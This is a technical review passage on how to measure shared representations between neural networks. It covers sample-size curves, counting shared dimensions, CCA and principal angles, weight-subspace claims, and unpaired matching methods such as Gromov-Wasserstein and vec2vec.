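*Relative Geometry of Neural Forecasters* (2026) follows much of this procedure. It uses similarities to anchors to compare a forecasting network with the system it predicts, the Lorenz equations for a simple chaotic flow. It tests 14 anchor counts between 1 and 999, with 30 random draws for each. Three matched anchors were enough for a fairly reliable estimate. Mismatched anchors gave a correlation near zero at every count. It makes sense that the estimate levels off early, because the Lorenz system has only three variables.

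To compare kinds of map, the tester needs to plot performance against sample size for each one. A rotation can perform better than a general linear map with few pairs and worse with many, in which case a comparison at one sample size only shows which map is better at that size.

### Reading the curve

If the score is still rising at the largest sample size, it is only a lower bound on how well the map could do with more data. Extrapolating to larger samples is risky unless the tester has checked the predicted curve against sample sizes left out of the fit.

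If accuracy levels off at the native ceiling as pairs are added, the map carries everything the probe needs. In *Model alignment using inter-modal bridges* (2025), accuracy on ImageNet photographs mapped into a text model's space reached roughly the level of a reference classifier once about 10% of the samples were paired. The paper attributes the weaker results with fewer pairs to errors by the algorithm that matched the unpaired samples, and another version of the method hadn't converged after 18 hours, so the weaker results don't necessarily mean that the spaces differed.

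If the curve is flat below the ceiling, more pairs of the same kind won't help. A may lack some of the information, the kind of map may be too restrictive, or the fitting texts may differ too much from the test texts. Training a probe directly on A checks the first explanation, trying a more flexible map checks the second, and fitting on pairs from the test domain checks the third.

Maiorca describes a case where retrieval stopped improving as anchors were added, which seems to be a limit of the map between the two spaces. A latent functional map, which matches smooth patterns on the two point clouds, reached a mean reciprocal rank above 0.8 with five anchors when retrieving words from a pool of 18,000. Adding more anchors made no difference, but using more of the smooth patterns did. Relative representations did better on a similar test with 300 anchors, so the two spaces had more in common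 than the plateau suggested.

The training score can mislead too. Gorbett and Jana fitted maps from OLMo-3-7B to Llama-3-8B on 100 to 6,000 samples. The test loss fell quickly up to 1,000 samples and then stayed around 0.86, while the training loss rose from 1.41 at 1,000 samples to 1.54 at 6,000. The rise more likely reflects less overfitting, not more, as they interpret it. With more data, the map can no longer memorise the noise, so in-sample fit gets worse, as the table above shows.

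Each sample on their horizontal axis was probably a text that supplied many token pairs, so the plateau at 1,000 samples may have required tens of thousands of pairs. If each sample had been a single pair, a barely penalised map fitted on 1,000 of them would have had a training loss close to zero, because OLMo's vectors have thousands of dimensions.

### Early plateaus and easy tasks

We'd expect an early plateau if the models share only a few dimensions, or if they share all of them but the task is easy.

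Two models, A and B, with 500 dimensions each, illustrate this. An easy concept, such as whether a text is in English or French, splits the inputs into two groups whose centres are 20 standard deviations apart. A harder concept depends on the sign of one ordinary coordinate. In the first scenario, B's representation is an exact rotation of A's. In the second, the models share only 20 dimensions, which include the easy concept but not the harder one. The table gives the accuracy of B's probes on vectors mapped from A, using the smallest-coefficient map and no noise in the shared dimensions. Chance accuracy is 50%.

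| Pairs | Easy concept, either scenario | Harder concept, all 500 dimensions shared | Harder concept, 20 dimensions shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | about 100% | 55% | 50% |
| 125 | about 100% | 66% | 50% |
| 250 | about 100% | 75% | 50% |
| 500 | 100% | 100% | 50% |

The easy probe works with 20 pairs in both scenarios because almost any sample of inputs reveals the direction that separates the two groups. The harder probe barely beats chance with 20 pairs because the map recovers only about 4% of the variance in an ordinary direction. As more pairs are added, the harder probe keeps improving in one scenario and stays at chance in the other, so only this probe distinguishes the two scenarios.

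This ambiguity affects the saturation curve in Gupta and colleagues' study. They fitted a rotation between CLIP and FLAVA, two image–text models, on photographs of pets. Accuracy levelled off after they had used 10 to 15 of the 37 breeds, or roughly 800 to 1,200 images. It also rose for breeds left out of the fitting, so the rotation did more than match the average positions of the breeds used to fit it. But accuracy measured only whether the right breed was chosen, and they say they haven't established gains for fine-grained retrieval. The plateau therefore shows that a modest sample is enough to transfer distinctions between breeds, but not how many pairs finer distinctions would need.

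Gorbett and Jana's results show how much the task can matter for the same two models. They mapped vectors from a Qwen embedding model into the space of one based on Mistral-7B, fitting the map on each task's own training data. For deciding whether a film review was positive, accuracy was 93.7% with the map and 94.5% without it. For deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, it was 78.5% with the map and 87.9% without. As a share of the native accuracy above chance, the map kept 98% on the first task and 83% on the second. (Some other rows of their results are less reliable, since they give OpenAI's model a native accuracy of 87.9% on the second task in one row and 59.1% in another.)

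### The size of the test set

A small test set makes any score noisy. If a transferred probe is right on 70 of 100 test questions, the standard error is about 4.6 percentage points, so a 5-point gap from the native ceiling could easily be due to chance.

Similarity scores can need far more inputs. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that most versions of CKA stabilised with 10,000 ImageNet images, but the version most sensitive to close neighbours needed 30,000. *Centered Kernel Distance* (Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2026) proves that CKA and the squared Procrustes distance have no unbiased estimator, so corrections can reduce the small-sample bias but can't eliminate it.

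They recommend a different score when data are limited. It is the distance between the two models' centred tables of dot products, whereas CKA is the cosine between them. The square of this distance, D², does have an unbiased estimator. With M inputs, and N_A and N_B units recorded from the two models, its variance is at most a constant times

D²·ε + ε², where ε = 1/M + 1/N_A + 1/N_B.

If the models differ, halving the error takes about four times as many inputs and units. This rate doesn't depend on the dimension of the input domain, so natural images don't require exponentially more data than simple inputs. The error from sampling units matters mainly in neuroscience, where a recording captures only some of the neurons. A tester who reads every unit and wants to compare only these two networks can ignore that error.

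For retrieval, adding candidates makes the test harder as well as more precise. Suppose each wrong candidate independently has a 0.1% chance of landing closer to the mapped vector than the right one does. With N candidates, top-1 accuracy is then 0.999^(N − 1), which is 97% for 32 candidates, 37% for 1,000 and almost zero for 10,000. Real accuracy falls more slowly because some inputs are much easier to match than others.

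Neighbour agreement changes in a similar way. *Back into Plato's Cave* showed that agreement between vision and language models fell sharply as the collection grew. The fall was even steeper when Koepke and colleagues counted only the nearest neighbour, from 0.058 in a collection of 1,024 items to 0.001 in one of 15 million. Many of the matches that remained in the largest collections were near-duplicate images that their filter had missed, so even the low scores may be slightly too high.

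Their method is a good model for this kind of test. They kept the same queries throughout and searched for neighbours in nested collections, each containing the previous one. A change in the score then comes from closer candidates becoming available, not from different queries. In the audio and video experiments, they also preprocessed the vectors once for the whole pool. As the collection grew from 1,024 items to a million, the average cosine similarity between a query and its nearest neighbour rose from 0.80 to 0.91 for the vision model and from 0.50 to 0.76 for the language model.

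They also tested other explanations for the collapse, but it persisted when they reselected the best layers at each size, replaced the captions with descriptions of about 500 words, or used other models.

The evidence for convergence depended on the size of the collection. With a million items, more capable language models no longer agreed more closely with the vision model when the comparison used each item's ten nearest neighbours, but they did when it used the nearest 1%. More capable language models therefore seem to share more of the vision model's broad categories, without agreeing more with it about which items are most alike.

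### The models' own training data

The number of training examples for each model can also affect alignment, before anyone fits a map. In *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, Umar and Laio (2026) trained pairs of small networks on separate noisy samples of the same problem to study this.

Their theory covers a two-layer linear network that learns to predict y = w·x + noise from n examples with d inputs each. Let α = n/d, and let SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, be the variance of the true weights divided by the variance of the noise. After training, the correlation ρ between the directions that the two networks have learned is

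- α·SNR / (SNR + 1/(1 − α)) when α is less than 1
- SNR / (SNR + 1/(α − 1)) when α is greater than 1.

With an SNR of 5, the correlation is 0.36 at α = 0.5, zero at α = 1, 0.83 at α = 2 and 0.98 at α = 10. Adding data can therefore reduce the agreement, although cleaner data always increase it. This drop has the same cause as the dip in held-out R². When n equals d, each network exactly fits the noise in its own training set, which is unrelated to the noise in the other.

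Simulations with 200 input units and 100 hidden units agreed with the theory. Umar and Laio measured alignment by how well an input's nearest neighbour in one network predicts how close the same two inputs are in the other. After they added a nonlinearity and reduced the hidden layer to 20 units, alignment dipped when the number of examples was close to the number of weights between the input and hidden layers (4,000), but it no longer fell to zero. They found a similar dip in image classifiers trained on separate sets of up to 25,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. Randomising more of the labels made the classifiers less alike.

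Better alignment didn't always mean better performance. In the linear networks with α above 1, raising the SNR made the representations more similar but didn't change the test error. With very small training sets, a higher SNR went with better alignment but worse test error. If two accurate models are poorly aligned after training, collecting more pairs to fit the map can't make their representations more similar.

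These results may not carry over to large language models. The theory reduces the whole hidden layer to a single learned direction, so its formula doesn't predict how many dimensions two large models will share. The image classifiers in each pair also started from the same initial weights, so they could be more aligned than fully independent networks.

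## Measuring how many dimensions are shared

Testing a claim that two models share a "low-dimensional subspace" requires counting the shared dimensions. The count depends on how much variance, correlation or probe accuracy a direction must add to qualify as shared.

### Sweeping the rank

The most direct method is to limit the alignment map to k directions, using reduced-rank regression, and see how the held-out score changes as k grows:

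1. Split the paired inputs by document into training, validation and test sets.
2. On the training set, fit maps of rank 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, up to the width of the narrower model. Score each one on the validation set.
3. Find the saturation rank, which is the smallest rank that reaches 99% of the best score.
4. Score the map of that rank on the test set, next to the full-rank map.
5. Repeat with more training pairs. Noise hides weak directions in small samples, so the saturation rank may keep rising.

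A synthetic pair with a known number of shared dimensions makes a good positive control.

The 99% threshold is a convention, and changing it can greatly change the result. Consider two 1,000-dimensional spaces that match perfectly, where the variance along the i-th direction is proportional to 1/i. The map needs 24 directions to explain half the variance, 473 to explain 90% and 928 to explain 99%. Real models can have spectra like this. In *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, Picozzi (2026) ranked directions in language models by how strongly they affect next-token probabilities, and found that the effect fell roughly as 1/i between ranks 2 and 80.

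Picozzi uses a smoother count, N(α) = Σ λᵢ/(λᵢ + α), where λᵢ is the size of the i-th direction's effect. A direction counts as almost 1 if λᵢ is far above α and almost 0 if it is far below. The count still depends on the choice of α. If λᵢ = 1/i in the example above, the count is about 46 for α = 0.1 and 239 for α = 0.01.

*A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* (Paris and Finn, 2026) shows how to apply a saturation rank to many targets at once. Paris and Finn fitted maps from language models to brain recordings of people listening to stories or watching a film. Because averaging the scores could hide recording sites that need more dimensions than most, they tracked five percentiles of the scores, from the 10th to the 90th, and required each to reach 99% of its own maximum. They excluded any percentile whose best correlation was 0.005 or less. Without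 that rule, the saturation rank of some layers rose by about 1,000 because the procedure was responding to noise.

Tens of dimensions, or 1% to 3% of the models' width, were enough, with an average of 20 for one podcast dataset. These low numbers may reflect the recordings more than the models, since Paris and Finn point out that coarse brain recordings may contain little signal to predict. The subspace also depended on the material people heard. Directions learned from one dataset were less efficient on another, and the drop in efficiency tended to be larger when the models' own principal components also transferred poorly (r = 0.58). Tests comparing two language models should therefore repeat the sweep on different kinds of text.

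### Canonical correlations and principal angles

Canonical correlation analysis gives one correlation for each pair of matched directions. The tester fits the directions on training inputs, measures their correlations on held-out inputs, and repeats both steps many times with the matching of inputs between the two models shuffled. One reasonable estimate of the number of shared dimensions is the number of real correlations above the 95th percentile of the largest correlations from each shuffle.

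Correlations measured on the fitting data are far too high to use without this control. For two unrelated Gaussian clouds with d dimensions each and n inputs, the largest correlation is about 2√(c(1 − c)), where c = d/n < ½. With 100 dimensions, that is 0.60 for 1,000 inputs and still 0.20 for 10,000.

*SharedSAE*, which trains one feature dictionary for several language models, compares the directions that different models use for the same features. CCA on the leading principal components scored 0.34 with the true matches and 0.17 with shuffled matches as a baseline, so chance accounts for half of the raw score.

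A direction's correlation can exceed the shuffled baseline and still be too weak to be of much use. With enough inputs, a correlation of 0.05 is statistically significant, but one projection then predicts only 0.25% of the variance in the other. The tester should therefore also report how many correlations exceed a higher level, such as 0.9.

Principal angles measure how closely two subspaces line up. They only make sense after alignment, so the tester first maps A's subspace into B's space. The tester then writes orthonormal bases for the two subspaces as the columns of Q_A and Q_B and computes the singular values of Q_AᵀQ_B, which are the cosines of the principal angles. For example, if A's mapped directions are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) and B's are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8), the cosines are 1 and 0.6. The subspaces share one direction exactly, and their other directions are 53 degrees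 apart.

A rotation can carry any k-dimensional subspace exactly onto any other, so the tester should fit the alignment on different texts from those used to find the subspaces. The comparison also needs a chance level, which is k/d for the average squared cosine between two random k-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space. For a space with 4,096 dimensions, that is about 0.01 when k is 50 but 0.24 when k is 1,000. Picozzi compared eigenvectors across model families after removing what the models had in common. Only about 9% of the raw overlap exceeded the chance level set by a matched null, and that was mostly in the leading directions.

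### Why variance and usefulness come apart

Suppose model B represents each text with two independent numbers, one for its length and one for whether it is harmful. Half the texts are harmful. The table shows how the result of a rank sweep would depend on what model A shares with B and how much of B's variance is due to harmfulness.

| What A shares with B | Harmfulness's share of B's variance | R² at rank 1 | R² at rank 2 | Saturation rank | Accuracy of B's harmfulness probe at that rank |
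|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 10% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 | 50% |
| Harmfulness only | 10% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 | 100% |
| Both | 10% | 0.90 | 1.00 | 2 | 100% |
| Both | 0.5% | 0.995 | 1.00 | 1 | 50% |

R² is a poor guide to the probe's accuracy in the first two rows. The last row shows the most dangerous case in practice, where the models share everything but a tester who stops at 99% of the best R² discards the only direction the probe uses. The sweep is therefore best run twice, scored once by R² and once by the accuracy of the component that has to transfer.

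Paris and Finn found the same split in real data. When they replaced the directions chosen for prediction with the language model's principal components, they generally needed hundreds of dimensions to reach the same performance.

Pandolfo, Grimaldi and colleagues (2026) limited maps between vision models to k dimensions and varied k. For each map, they measured the squared error and the accuracy of the target model's linear classifier on the mapped vectors. Their dataset, *SEMASIA*, contains activations from about 1,700 pretrained models on eight image collections. For this test, they used CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of photographs, and pairs of models that differed in one respect, such as architecture or the amount of pretraining data. With small k, a truncated linear map kept most of the accuracy, while CCA and a method based on cluster centres got much worse.

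Pandolfo and colleagues first rescale both spaces to have equal variance in every direction. Their formulas then imply that the linear map and CCA select essentially the same k directions from A, so the gap between the two methods doesn't mean they found different numbers of shared dimensions. The methods differ in how they turn the k coordinates along those directions back into a vector in B's space. For example, the linear map, unlike their version of CCA, shrinks each direction in proportion to its canonical correlation, so weak matches add less noise.

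High accuracy at small k is also limited evidence of a shared space. A linear classifier with ten classes picks the highest of ten scores, so its decision depends only on the differences between them, which involve at most nine directions. A map that preserved only those directions would match the native accuracy exactly.

### Separating the shared part from the rest

Picozzi took a different approach, splitting the relations between inputs into a shared part and a model-specific part. The study starts from the models' outputs. For two contexts x and y, the distance is

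d(x, y) = 2 arccos Σ √(p(a | x) p(a | y)),

where the sum runs over possible next tokens a. Each model gives a table of distances between the same contexts, so the models don't need a common vocabulary or an alignment map. Across ten models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, including recurrent and state-space models as well as transformers, the average rank correlation between these tables was 0.88. For distances between middle-layer activations, it was 0.62.

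Training largely explains the higher figure. Picozzi proves that, for a closely related distance and a common vocabulary, the mean squared difference between two models' tables is at most 4(ε_A + ε_B), where ε is a model's KL divergence from the true distribution of text. Two models that predict text well enough must therefore agree on these distances, even if their internal representations differ. The 0.62 is more relevant to whether models share a representation space, although stretching a hidden layer can change this figure without changing the model's behaviour.

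To find the shared part, Picozzi converted each table to ranks and averaged the ranks across models. The average is the consensus, and a model's residual is its deviation from it. A linear probe then sorted contexts into eight semantic categories using their distances to 40 anchors, with a chance accuracy of 0.125.

| What the probe used | Tested on the same model | Tested on another model |
|---|---|---|
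| The full distances | 0.724 | 0.659 |
| The residual only | 0.407 | 0.091 |

The probe kept 89% of its above-chance accuracy when applied to another model, and reached an accuracy of 0.700 with the consensus alone. The residual also contained information about the categories, but it was arranged differently in each model, so the probe couldn't use it in other models.

The score of 0.091 is below chance, probably because Picozzi defined the residual as a deviation from the models' average. These deviations sum to zero, so if one model places two contexts further apart than the average does, the others must place them closer together on average. With ten models, this alone gives the residuals an average correlation of about −0.11. The low score therefore isn't evidence that the models represent meaning in opposing ways.

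This split shows that most of the category information is shared, but it doesn't identify k directions in either model's activations. A tester who wants to transfer an ordinary activation probe still needs a map and a rank sweep.

### Sharing features without a small subspace

Two models might also share many features while using only a few of them on any one input. *SharedSAE* tests this with four frozen language models with about 1 billion parameters each, from the Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3 families. Each model gets an encoder, which turns its activation into strengths for 32,768 shared features, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from 128 of those features. The training loss includes the error from rebuilding one model's activation with another model's feature strengths.

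The dictionary explained 72.6% of the variance in the target model on average, compared with 61.0% for a ridge map fitted on 1.7 million paired positions. It outperformed the ridge map for all 12 ordered pairs of models, by 8.5 to 17.9 percentage points, and longer training raised its average to 74.9%. The ridge score is therefore not an upper limit on what the models share.

The comparison favours the dictionary, though. In the main test, the method selects features using votes from all four models, including the target, whose activation the dictionary must predict. It also rescales the feature strengths using information from the target, whereas the ridge map's only input is the source model's activation.

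In a stricter test, the researchers chose the features using only the source model and fixed the scale in advance. They then fed the rebuilt activations into the target model and measured how well it predicted text. With 0 as the score for replacing every activation with the average and 1 as normal performance, the mapped features scored 0.92 to 0.96, compared with 0.95 to 0.97 for the target's own features. However, the mapped features changed the target's predictions more, with a KL divergence from its normal output of 0.45 to 0.65, compared with 0.27 to 0.32 for its own features.

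When 128 features were selected separately for each model, an average of 59 were common to all four, compared with about 3 by chance. Some of this overlap comes from the training, which pushed the encoders to use the same features. The amount shared also varied with depth. In an earlier version of the experiment, the dictionary explained 65.2% of the variance between models halfway through the networks and 60.2% near the end.

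Each input uses only 128 features, but different inputs use different ones, so the features don't all lie in one 128-dimensional subspace. A text about cooking might use one set and a piece of computer code another, and together the sets could span the whole space. A rank sweep could then find hundreds or thousands of shared dimensions.

### Shared weights are a different claim

In *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) make the broader claim that networks with the same architecture converge on a shared low-dimensional subspace of weights, largely regardless of their initialisation, task or data. They stacked the corresponding weight matrices of more than 1,200 models, subtracted an average, and looked for the few directions in each layer that captured most of the variation. They then rebuilt individual models from those directions alone. Five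 new vision transformers, rebuilt using a 16-dimensional subspace derived from about 500 others, reached 87.8% accuracy, compared with 91.3% for the originals.

Many of these models were not independent. 500 are adapters (small sets of weight changes) for a single Mistral-7B model, and 50 are fine-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B. Kaushik and colleagues say that the roughly 500 vision transformers had varied initialisations, but a commenter called modeless objected in the Hacker News thread *The universal weight subspace hypothesis* (lukeplato, 2025) that they are all fine-tuned copies of one base model. If modeless is right, more than 1,000 of the models share a starting point with many others in the collection.

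Fine-tuned copies of one model would share a subspace even if independent training never produced one. Each copy has weights W₀ + Δᵢ, where W₀ is the base model's weights and Δᵢ is the change from fine-tuning. If the changes are small, every copy inherits the directions that W₀ uses. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) found that post-trained models' weights kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with those of their base models. Reordering the attention heads, which needn't change what the network computes, cut the similarity of the attention weights to between 0.07 and 0.15. Nothing in independent training makes two models order their heads the same way, so comparing their raw weights can miss a real match.

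The models trained from scratch are better evidence, but there are few of them. In the same thread, mlpro pointed out that the paper also covers such models, and modeless replied that the experiment used only five ResNet-50 image classifiers and that one of the rebuilt versions was "pretty bad". That model's accuracy on photographs of pets fell from 93.48% to 83.81% when it was rebuilt. A further analysis used nine ResNet-50 models trained from scratch on different datasets, and their average accuracy fell only from 81.00% to 77.91%. This result is harder to dismiss because the nine models have no common base. To judge it, one would want to know the accuracy for a random subspace of the same size.

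The paper's theory doesn't settle the question either. Kaushik and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, one can reliably estimate a shared subspace from enough tasks, but they say this doesn't show a low-dimensional one exists. Their argument linking functions to weights also assumes that all the models start from the same weights.

Even if the hypothesis is true, it doesn't imply that the models' activations share a small subspace. For example, if every model's weight matrix is a multiple of the identity matrix, the weights vary along a single dimension, but the activations can fill the whole space. Models can also have similar activations without similar weights, because many different settings of the weights can produce the same activations. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) studied transformers up to the size of Pythia-70M and found that models trained from different random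 seeds had activations related by a rotation, while no such relation held between their weights.

Kaushik and colleagues compared models only within each architecture, because they knew of no method for comparing weight subspaces across architectures. *Position* (2026), which argues for AI systems that generate other networks' weights, nevertheless cites the hypothesis as evidence of subspaces shared across architectures.

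### How low is "low-dimensional"?

For a single narrow task, the number of shared dimensions can be very low. Nine directions are enough for any linear classifier with ten classes, and about 20 were enough to predict the podcast recordings. Paris and Finn report 1% to 3%, which would be about 40 to 120 dimensions in a model with 4,096.

None of this evidence shows that so few dimensions are enough to reproduce another model's whole representation. The ridge maps in *SharedSAE* had no rank limit and still left 39% of the variance unexplained, and the dictionary that did better used thousands of features. A rank sweep on small language models, covered below with the tests of classifiers and output layers, tests this more directly.

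The two kinds of result are compatible. In the example where variance falls as 1/i, the first 50 of 1,000 directions hold 60% of the variance. A map restricted to those 50 could transfer every probe a safety team currently uses but fail on a new probe whose concept lies in the other 950.

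## Matching spaces without paired examples

A flexible map fitted to paired inputs can connect spaces that have little in common. If a method that uses only the shapes of the two point clouds finds the right matches, those matches can't be a product of fitting to pairs. Failure is weaker evidence that the spaces differ, because the search may have missed a match that exists.

Unpaired tests also vary in difficulty. In the easiest kind, both models process the same inputs and the tester shuffles the order, so every point has an exact counterpart. Matching point clouds made from different inputs is harder, and usually harder still when the inputs come from different collections.

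### Translating words without a dictionary

Word vectors were the first large test bed. Mikolov and colleagues had used a dictionary to map English word vectors to Spanish ones. Conneau and colleagues, in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data* (2017), managed without one:

1. Train a matrix W together with a discriminator, a classifier that tries to tell mapped English vectors from real Spanish ones. Training adjusts W to fool the discriminator, which pushes the two clouds to overlap.
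2. Apply W to frequent words, which make the most reliable anchors, and keep the pairs of words that are each other's nearest neighbours.
3. Fit an orthogonal Procrustes map on these pairs as though they came from a dictionary.
4. Use the new map to find better pairs, and repeat.

Some vectors are close to almost all others and attract too many matches. To correct for this, the method measures similarity as 2cos(Wx, y) − r(Wx) − r(y), where r is a vector's average cosine with its nearest neighbours in the other language. This raised the accuracy of the adversarial map by 8.4 percentage points for Spanish to English. For some language pairs, the full method did as well as methods that used a dictionary.

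The adversarial step is the weak point, since W can fool the discriminator and still translate badly. *Two Way Adversarial Unsupervised Word Translation* (2019) tries to prevent this by also training a map back to the first language. *Unsupervised Alignment of Embeddings with Wasserstein Procrustes* (2018) drops the discriminator and alternates between matching points and fitting a rotation. This method did significantly better than adversarial training, and about as well as a method that needed hundreds of random starts.

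English and Spanish are an easy case because they are related and both have large corpora on similar topics. *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction* (2018), by Søgaard and colleagues, found that the adversarial method did much worse on some languages with rich word endings, such as Finnish, and on corpora from different domains. Starting from words spelled the same in both languages was more reliable, so at least some of these failures came from the search rather than from a mismatch between the spaces. In 2020, Vulić and colleagues attributed much of the variation between language pairs to small corpora and short training, and less to differences between the languages.

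### Language models matched with a seed dictionary

Two studies from 2026 test for a similar correspondence between separately trained language models. Both fit their maps on known translations, either a seed dictionary or parallel sentences, so they are paired tests.

Zhou and colleagues used the Goldfish models, which share an architecture but have separate vocabularies, weights and training texts. They computed a rotation from about 4,000 pairs of translated sentences. It retrieved the right sentence 88.7% of the time, compared with 0.2% without a map. The models' representations were more similar for related languages, with a last-layer CKA of 0.82 for English and German and 0.64 for Chinese and Arabic. An unpaired method would probably do worse on distant languages here too, but they didn't test one.

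Wasserman and Beauchemin (2026), in *Right Tool, Right Job*, trained a small GPT-2 on 92 million words of French and mapped its word vectors to those of OpenAI's English GPT-2. They fitted a rotation on 194 word pairs and held out another 48. The correct translation ranked first for an average of 68.8% of held-out words across five training runs, with a standard deviation of 8.6 points.

This test is easier than it sounds, since the stated chance level of 3.8% implies only about 26 candidates, and a random rotation scored 11.5%. The word pairs came from only 73 dictionary entries, expanded into their inflected forms. Unless the split kept each entry's forms together, the map could have been trained on one form of a verb and tested on another.

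Wasserman and Beauchemin also mapped the French model to an English model that had failed to learn grammar. Accuracy was only 25%, which they interpret as a sign that alignment depends on grammatical competence. But a score of 25% is impossible with 26 candidates and possible with 48 (12 correct), so this test may have used more candidates.

### Comparing tables of distances

Gromov–Wasserstein matching, a form of optimal transport, compares the distances within each cloud. Let D_A(i, k) be the distance between points i and k in model A, and D_B(j, l) the distance between points j and l in model B. The method looks for weights T that minimise

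Σ (D_A(i, k) − D_B(j, l))² · T_ij · T_kl,

where T_ij says how much of point i to match to point j, and every point has the same total weight. The cost is low when points that are close together in A go to points that are close together in B.

For example, suppose that in A the distances are 3 between "cat" and "dog", 4 between "dog" and "car", and 5 between "cat" and "car". B has three unlabelled points p, q and r, with distances of 4 between p and q, 5 between q and r, and 3 between p and r. "Dog" matches p because each is at distances 3 and 4 from the other two points in its space. "Cat" matches r because each is at distances 3 and 5, which leaves q for "car". Of the six possible matchings, only this one makes all the distances agree.

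#### The symmetry problem

Now suppose that "cat", "dog", "car" and "bus" sit at the corners of a square in both models. Of the 24 ways to match the corners, eight preserve every distance: four rotations (counting the one that moves nothing) and four reflections. These eight fit equally well, but only one is right. Two of the others get two words right, and the remaining five get every word wrong. A method that picks one of the eight at random gets an average of one word in four right, the same as picking from all 24 at random.

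A discriminator can't separate the eight matchings either, because they all produce the same cloud. Irregularities in the cloud can rule some of them out. If one corner moves outwards along its diagonal in both models, the only matchings left are the right one and the reflection that swaps that corner's two neighbours.

Syrota, Lopez I Serrano and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations*. If two models assign the same distances to the data, those distances and the distribution of points determine the correct map if and only if the data have no symmetry. A symmetry here is a rearrangement that moves some points but preserves both the distances and the distribution. Exact symmetry is rare, since an arbitrarily small change to the distribution can break it. If both models have processed the same inputs, the match can be recovered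 even when the distribution is symmetric, because a random sample from it is almost never symmetric.

Near-symmetry is more of a problem in practice. Syrota and colleagues matched separately trained models of celebrity faces. A face and its mirror image are about equally common, so flipping every picture barely changes the distribution of images. The matching succeeded in 28 of 35 runs. In the failed runs, the maps sent 87% to 99% of faces to their mirror images and at most 11% to the correct face.

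Some training losses are designed to create symmetry. The loss for the JEPA variant discussed earlier, for example, imposes a Gaussian distribution on the model's vectors, and this distribution is unchanged by any rotation. Syrota and colleagues point out that this loss gives two such models matching distances but also obscures which rotation maps one model's vectors onto the other's.

#### Which distances, and which search

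The result also depends on how the tester measures distance. Syrota and colleagues compared image autoencoders that shared training images but assumed different distributions for their vectors. Straight-line distances in the two models correlated at only 0.71 on one dataset and 0.61 on another. When they instead measured distance by how much the decoded picture changes along a path between two points, the correlations were above 0.97. On pictures of clothing, their unpaired method found the right match among 10,000 candidates 87% of the time. A rotation fitted on true pairs found it only 7% of the time, so two spaces can share a geometry that a rotation doesn't capture.

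The search can fail even with suitable distances. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (Schnaus, Dagès et al., 2026) compares starting points for matching two text-embedding models, GTR and GTE, which turn whole passages into vectors. The score is the share of wrong candidates that lie closer to the mapped vector than the right one, which is 0 for a perfect match and 0.5 by chance. Standard Gromov–Wasserstein matching scored 0.455 from a random start and 0.527 from a uniform one. Matching cluster centres first, with a strong solver, scored 0.000. A tester who tried only the standard method would have wrongly concluded that the spaces had no common shape.

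### vec2vec

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, introduced vec2vec, which translates between text-embedding models without pairs. Small neural networks carry each model's vectors into a common space and back out into either model's space. Training combines four losses:

- **Adversarial:** discriminators should be unable to tell translated vectors from real ones, or to tell which model a vector in the common space came from.
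- **Reconstruction:** a vector that enters the common space and returns to its own model should come back unchanged.
- **Cycle consistency:** a vector translated from A to B and back to A should also come back unchanged.
- **Vector space preservation:** the dot products between texts should be the same before and after translation.

Points can make a perfect round trip even under a wrong map, so the second and third losses can't identify the right match by themselves.

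Jha and colleagues trained each translator on two sets of a million passages that had no passages in common. They tested the translators on new passages, ranking 8,192 candidate vectors at a time. Across the 20 translation directions between five models, the right vector ranked first 82% to 100% of the time.

Six of those directions are weak evidence. They connect GTE, E5 and Stella, which all build on the language model BERT, and the right vector came first at least 99% of the time even without a map. This suggests that the three models kept much of a common starting point. The other 14 directions connect models with different backbones, and without a map the right vector came first about 0% of the time. vec2vec still scored between 82% and 100%, which is strong evidence of a shared geometry. But developers generally train such models so that the angles between vectors reflect similarity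 of meaning, so the result may not extend to the hidden layers of ordinary language models.

The translators did much worse outside their training conditions. On medical records, accuracy between models with different backbones ranged from 1% to 60%. Translation to or from the image–text model CLIP ranged from 0% to 72%. For one pair, reducing one model's training set to 50,000 vectors lowered accuracy from 92% to 81%, and reducing it to 10,000 lowered accuracy to 1%.

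Training was also unstable. With a fixed training budget, 14 of 15 runs reached 80% accuracy for a related pair, but only 3 of 15 did for an unrelated pair. Jha and colleagues report the best of several starts. They found that accuracy for one pair fell from 91% to 0% when they removed the cycle, dot-product or common-space adversarial loss. Because so many runs fail even with every loss present, showing that each loss is essential would take many runs.

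### Simpler methods and replications

Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, replaced the neural networks with a nearly orthogonal matrix:

1. Group each model's vectors into 20 clusters.
2. Match the cluster centres by comparing the two tables of similarities between them.
3. Describe every text by its similarity to the matched centres. Repeat the first three steps 30 times and join the descriptions, so that a few bad matches do little harm.
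4. Pair each vector in A with the average of the 50 vectors in B whose descriptions are most similar, and fit a Procrustes map.
5. Map A's vectors into B, find their nearest neighbours there, refit, and repeat.

Dar's method took under ten minutes on an ordinary processor, compared with one to seven days on a GPU for vec2vec, and used about 52,000 texts instead of two million. It ranked the correct vector first 96% to 100% of the time. Repeated runs gave almost identical results, except that for one pair of models the method sometimes settled on a worse solution, with about 90% accuracy. Dar's result is stronger evidence of a shared space than vec2vec's, because a nearly rigid map is much less able to make dissimilar spaces match.

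Schnaus and colleagues built on this method with a better solver for matching the clusters. They also reran vec2vec on ten pairs of text encoders, where it averaged 0.41 on their score, close to the chance level of 0.5, while mini-vec2vec scored 0.0003. The gap between the rerun and the original vec2vec results fits the instability that Jha and colleagues describe.

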